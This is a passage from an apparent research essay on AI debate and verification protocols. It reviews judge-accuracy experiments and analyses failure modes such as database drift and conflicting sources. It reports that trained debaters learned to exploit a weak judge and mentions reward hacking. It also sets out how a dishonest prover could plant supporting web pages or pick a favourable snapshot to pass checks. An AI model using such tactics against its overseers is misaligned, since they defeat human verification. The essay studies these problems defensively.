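Debate raised judges' accuracy over their first answers by about 7 points in the COVID-19 experiment and 16 in the newer one. The second gain looks larger partly because the judges in those debates started below chance, while the judges in the consultancies started slightly above it. Judges' final answers were about 9 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy.

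A judge who is right 57.6% of the time is a poor oracle. Even if all errors were independent and every question equally hard, a developer would need a majority vote of roughly 230 such judges to reduce the error rate to 1%. UK AISI had asked whether weighting judges by confidence, or pooling them, would help. The weighted vote did help, which fits the finding that highly confident answers after a debate were more reliable. But no voting or discussion method significantly improved groups of language models, even with more judges.

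Discussion could also do harm. In panels of similar judges, minorities that started with the right answer abandoned it more often than minorities that started with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. This is some evidence that similar judges share errors that discussion doesn't remove.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate improves answers to related questions that it didn't cover. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which they describe as transfer, but the p-value was 1.0, so the result gives no statistical support for the claim. Transfer would matter for the oracle model because a protocol could need fewer queries if correcting one of a judge's answers reliably corrected others.

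In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used weaker language models to judge stronger ones on programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known solutions. One model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debate setup, a critic could then agree or disagree. Judges were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no significant difference for the other two.

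Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs where debate failed, the judges checked far less once a critic had spoken, and treated its objections as testimony to summarize. An oracle would answer just as carefully whether or not another speaker was present. The wording of the instructions also mattered, and for one pair a simpler prompt cut the gain from 14.0 points to 7.3. Because they tested only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues regard their condition for when debate helps as a hypothesis. They also found no measurable benefit from adding rebuttals to a single critique.

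None of these experiments trained the debaters to exploit the judge, so they provide little evidence about errors a model can deliberately target. Carro and colleagues report mixed evidence from recent training studies. Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker model as judge improved mathematical reasoning, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 that debate training led to less reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the developer wanted) than ordinary training on AI feedback.

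UK AISI notes that recent human experiments haven't used cross-examination, and it lists trials of prover-estimator debate with people as future work. It also wants experiments on whether small changes to human answers overturn a result. Irving considers most experiments since the original debate work too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. A positive result from short debates therefore doesn't show that obfuscated arguments are no longer a problem.

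### Records that change while someone is checking

Unlike a human judge, a live database doesn't get tired and isn't swayed by a debater's tone. But an oracle is a single fixed function, while a live database can change, so the verifier may get a different answer to the same query than the prover got an hour earlier.

Suppose a prover honestly runs a program that looks up 10,000 records, and 0.5% of them change before the verifier checks 90 at random. The verifier has about a 36% chance of checking at least one changed record, and if it rejects at the first mismatch, it will then reject the honest prover. If it tolerates some mismatches, a dishonest prover can blame its lies on updates. A computation that is robust to 5% wrong answers could tolerate both updates and lies, but updates of 0.5% leave only 4.5% for lies.

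A changed record does more damage when lookups depend on earlier answers, because one change near the start may send the program to entirely different records afterwards. In a debate, Alice and Bob could both be honest but disagree about most of the run because they ran the same program at different times. When the judge queries the database at the end, the answer might match neither of theirs.

A fixed snapshot of a live database ensures that every party queries the same function, as the theorems assume. Before the prover starts, the database owner saves a copy and publishes the root of a hash tree over its records. Anyone can then serve the records, because the parties can check them against the root and detect any alteration.

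If the prover can choose the snapshot from a year's daily copies, it needs only one day when the register contained an error in its favour. The parties should therefore fix the date, or a rule for picking it, before the prover can search the copies. Snapshots also go out of date, as signed records do, so a buyer who needs a supplier with a current licence has to ask for a recent copy.

### Contradictory and planted entries

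A snapshot of the web preserves contradictions between sources. An official register may list a company as licensed while a newspaper reports that it lost its licence. Looking up "Is this company licensed?" then has no single answer, whereas a query about a specific record, such as "What does version 12 of the register contain for this company?", does have one.

The program M needs a written rule for resolving conflicts between sources, such as preferring the register or taking a majority of three named sources. The protocol can check that the prover applied the rule, but the people who agree on M must decide whether the rule is good. Without a rule, a prover could show only that *some* source supports its claim, which is easy to do for almost any claim on the web. An opposing debater could then quote a source that contradicts it, and the judge would have two accurate quotations with no agreed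 way to choose between them.

A party to the dispute may also write some of the sources. Suppose M checks whether most pages on a topic support a claim, and 40 of 99 do. The prover publishes 20 new supporting pages, which raises the count to 60 of 119, a majority, and then runs M honestly. Random checks find no false answers, because the pages contain what the prover reports. An opponent who can only dispute whether the prover ran M correctly has no grounds to object.

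Robustness doesn't help against planted pages either, because it limits the effect of answers that differ from the oracle's, whereas planting a page changes the oracle itself. If pages are easy to publish, the prover can add as many as it needs, so the attack can exceed any fixed error fraction the protocol tolerates.

The defence against planted pages has to come from the choice of oracle and M. A snapshot from before the parties knew about the question excludes pages written to influence the answer. M can also accept only sources that neither party can edit, or count all pages from one publisher as a single source. In a debate, M could include a step where a person judges whether a disputed page looks planted. This lets the opponent raise the problem, but it makes the result depend on human judgment again.
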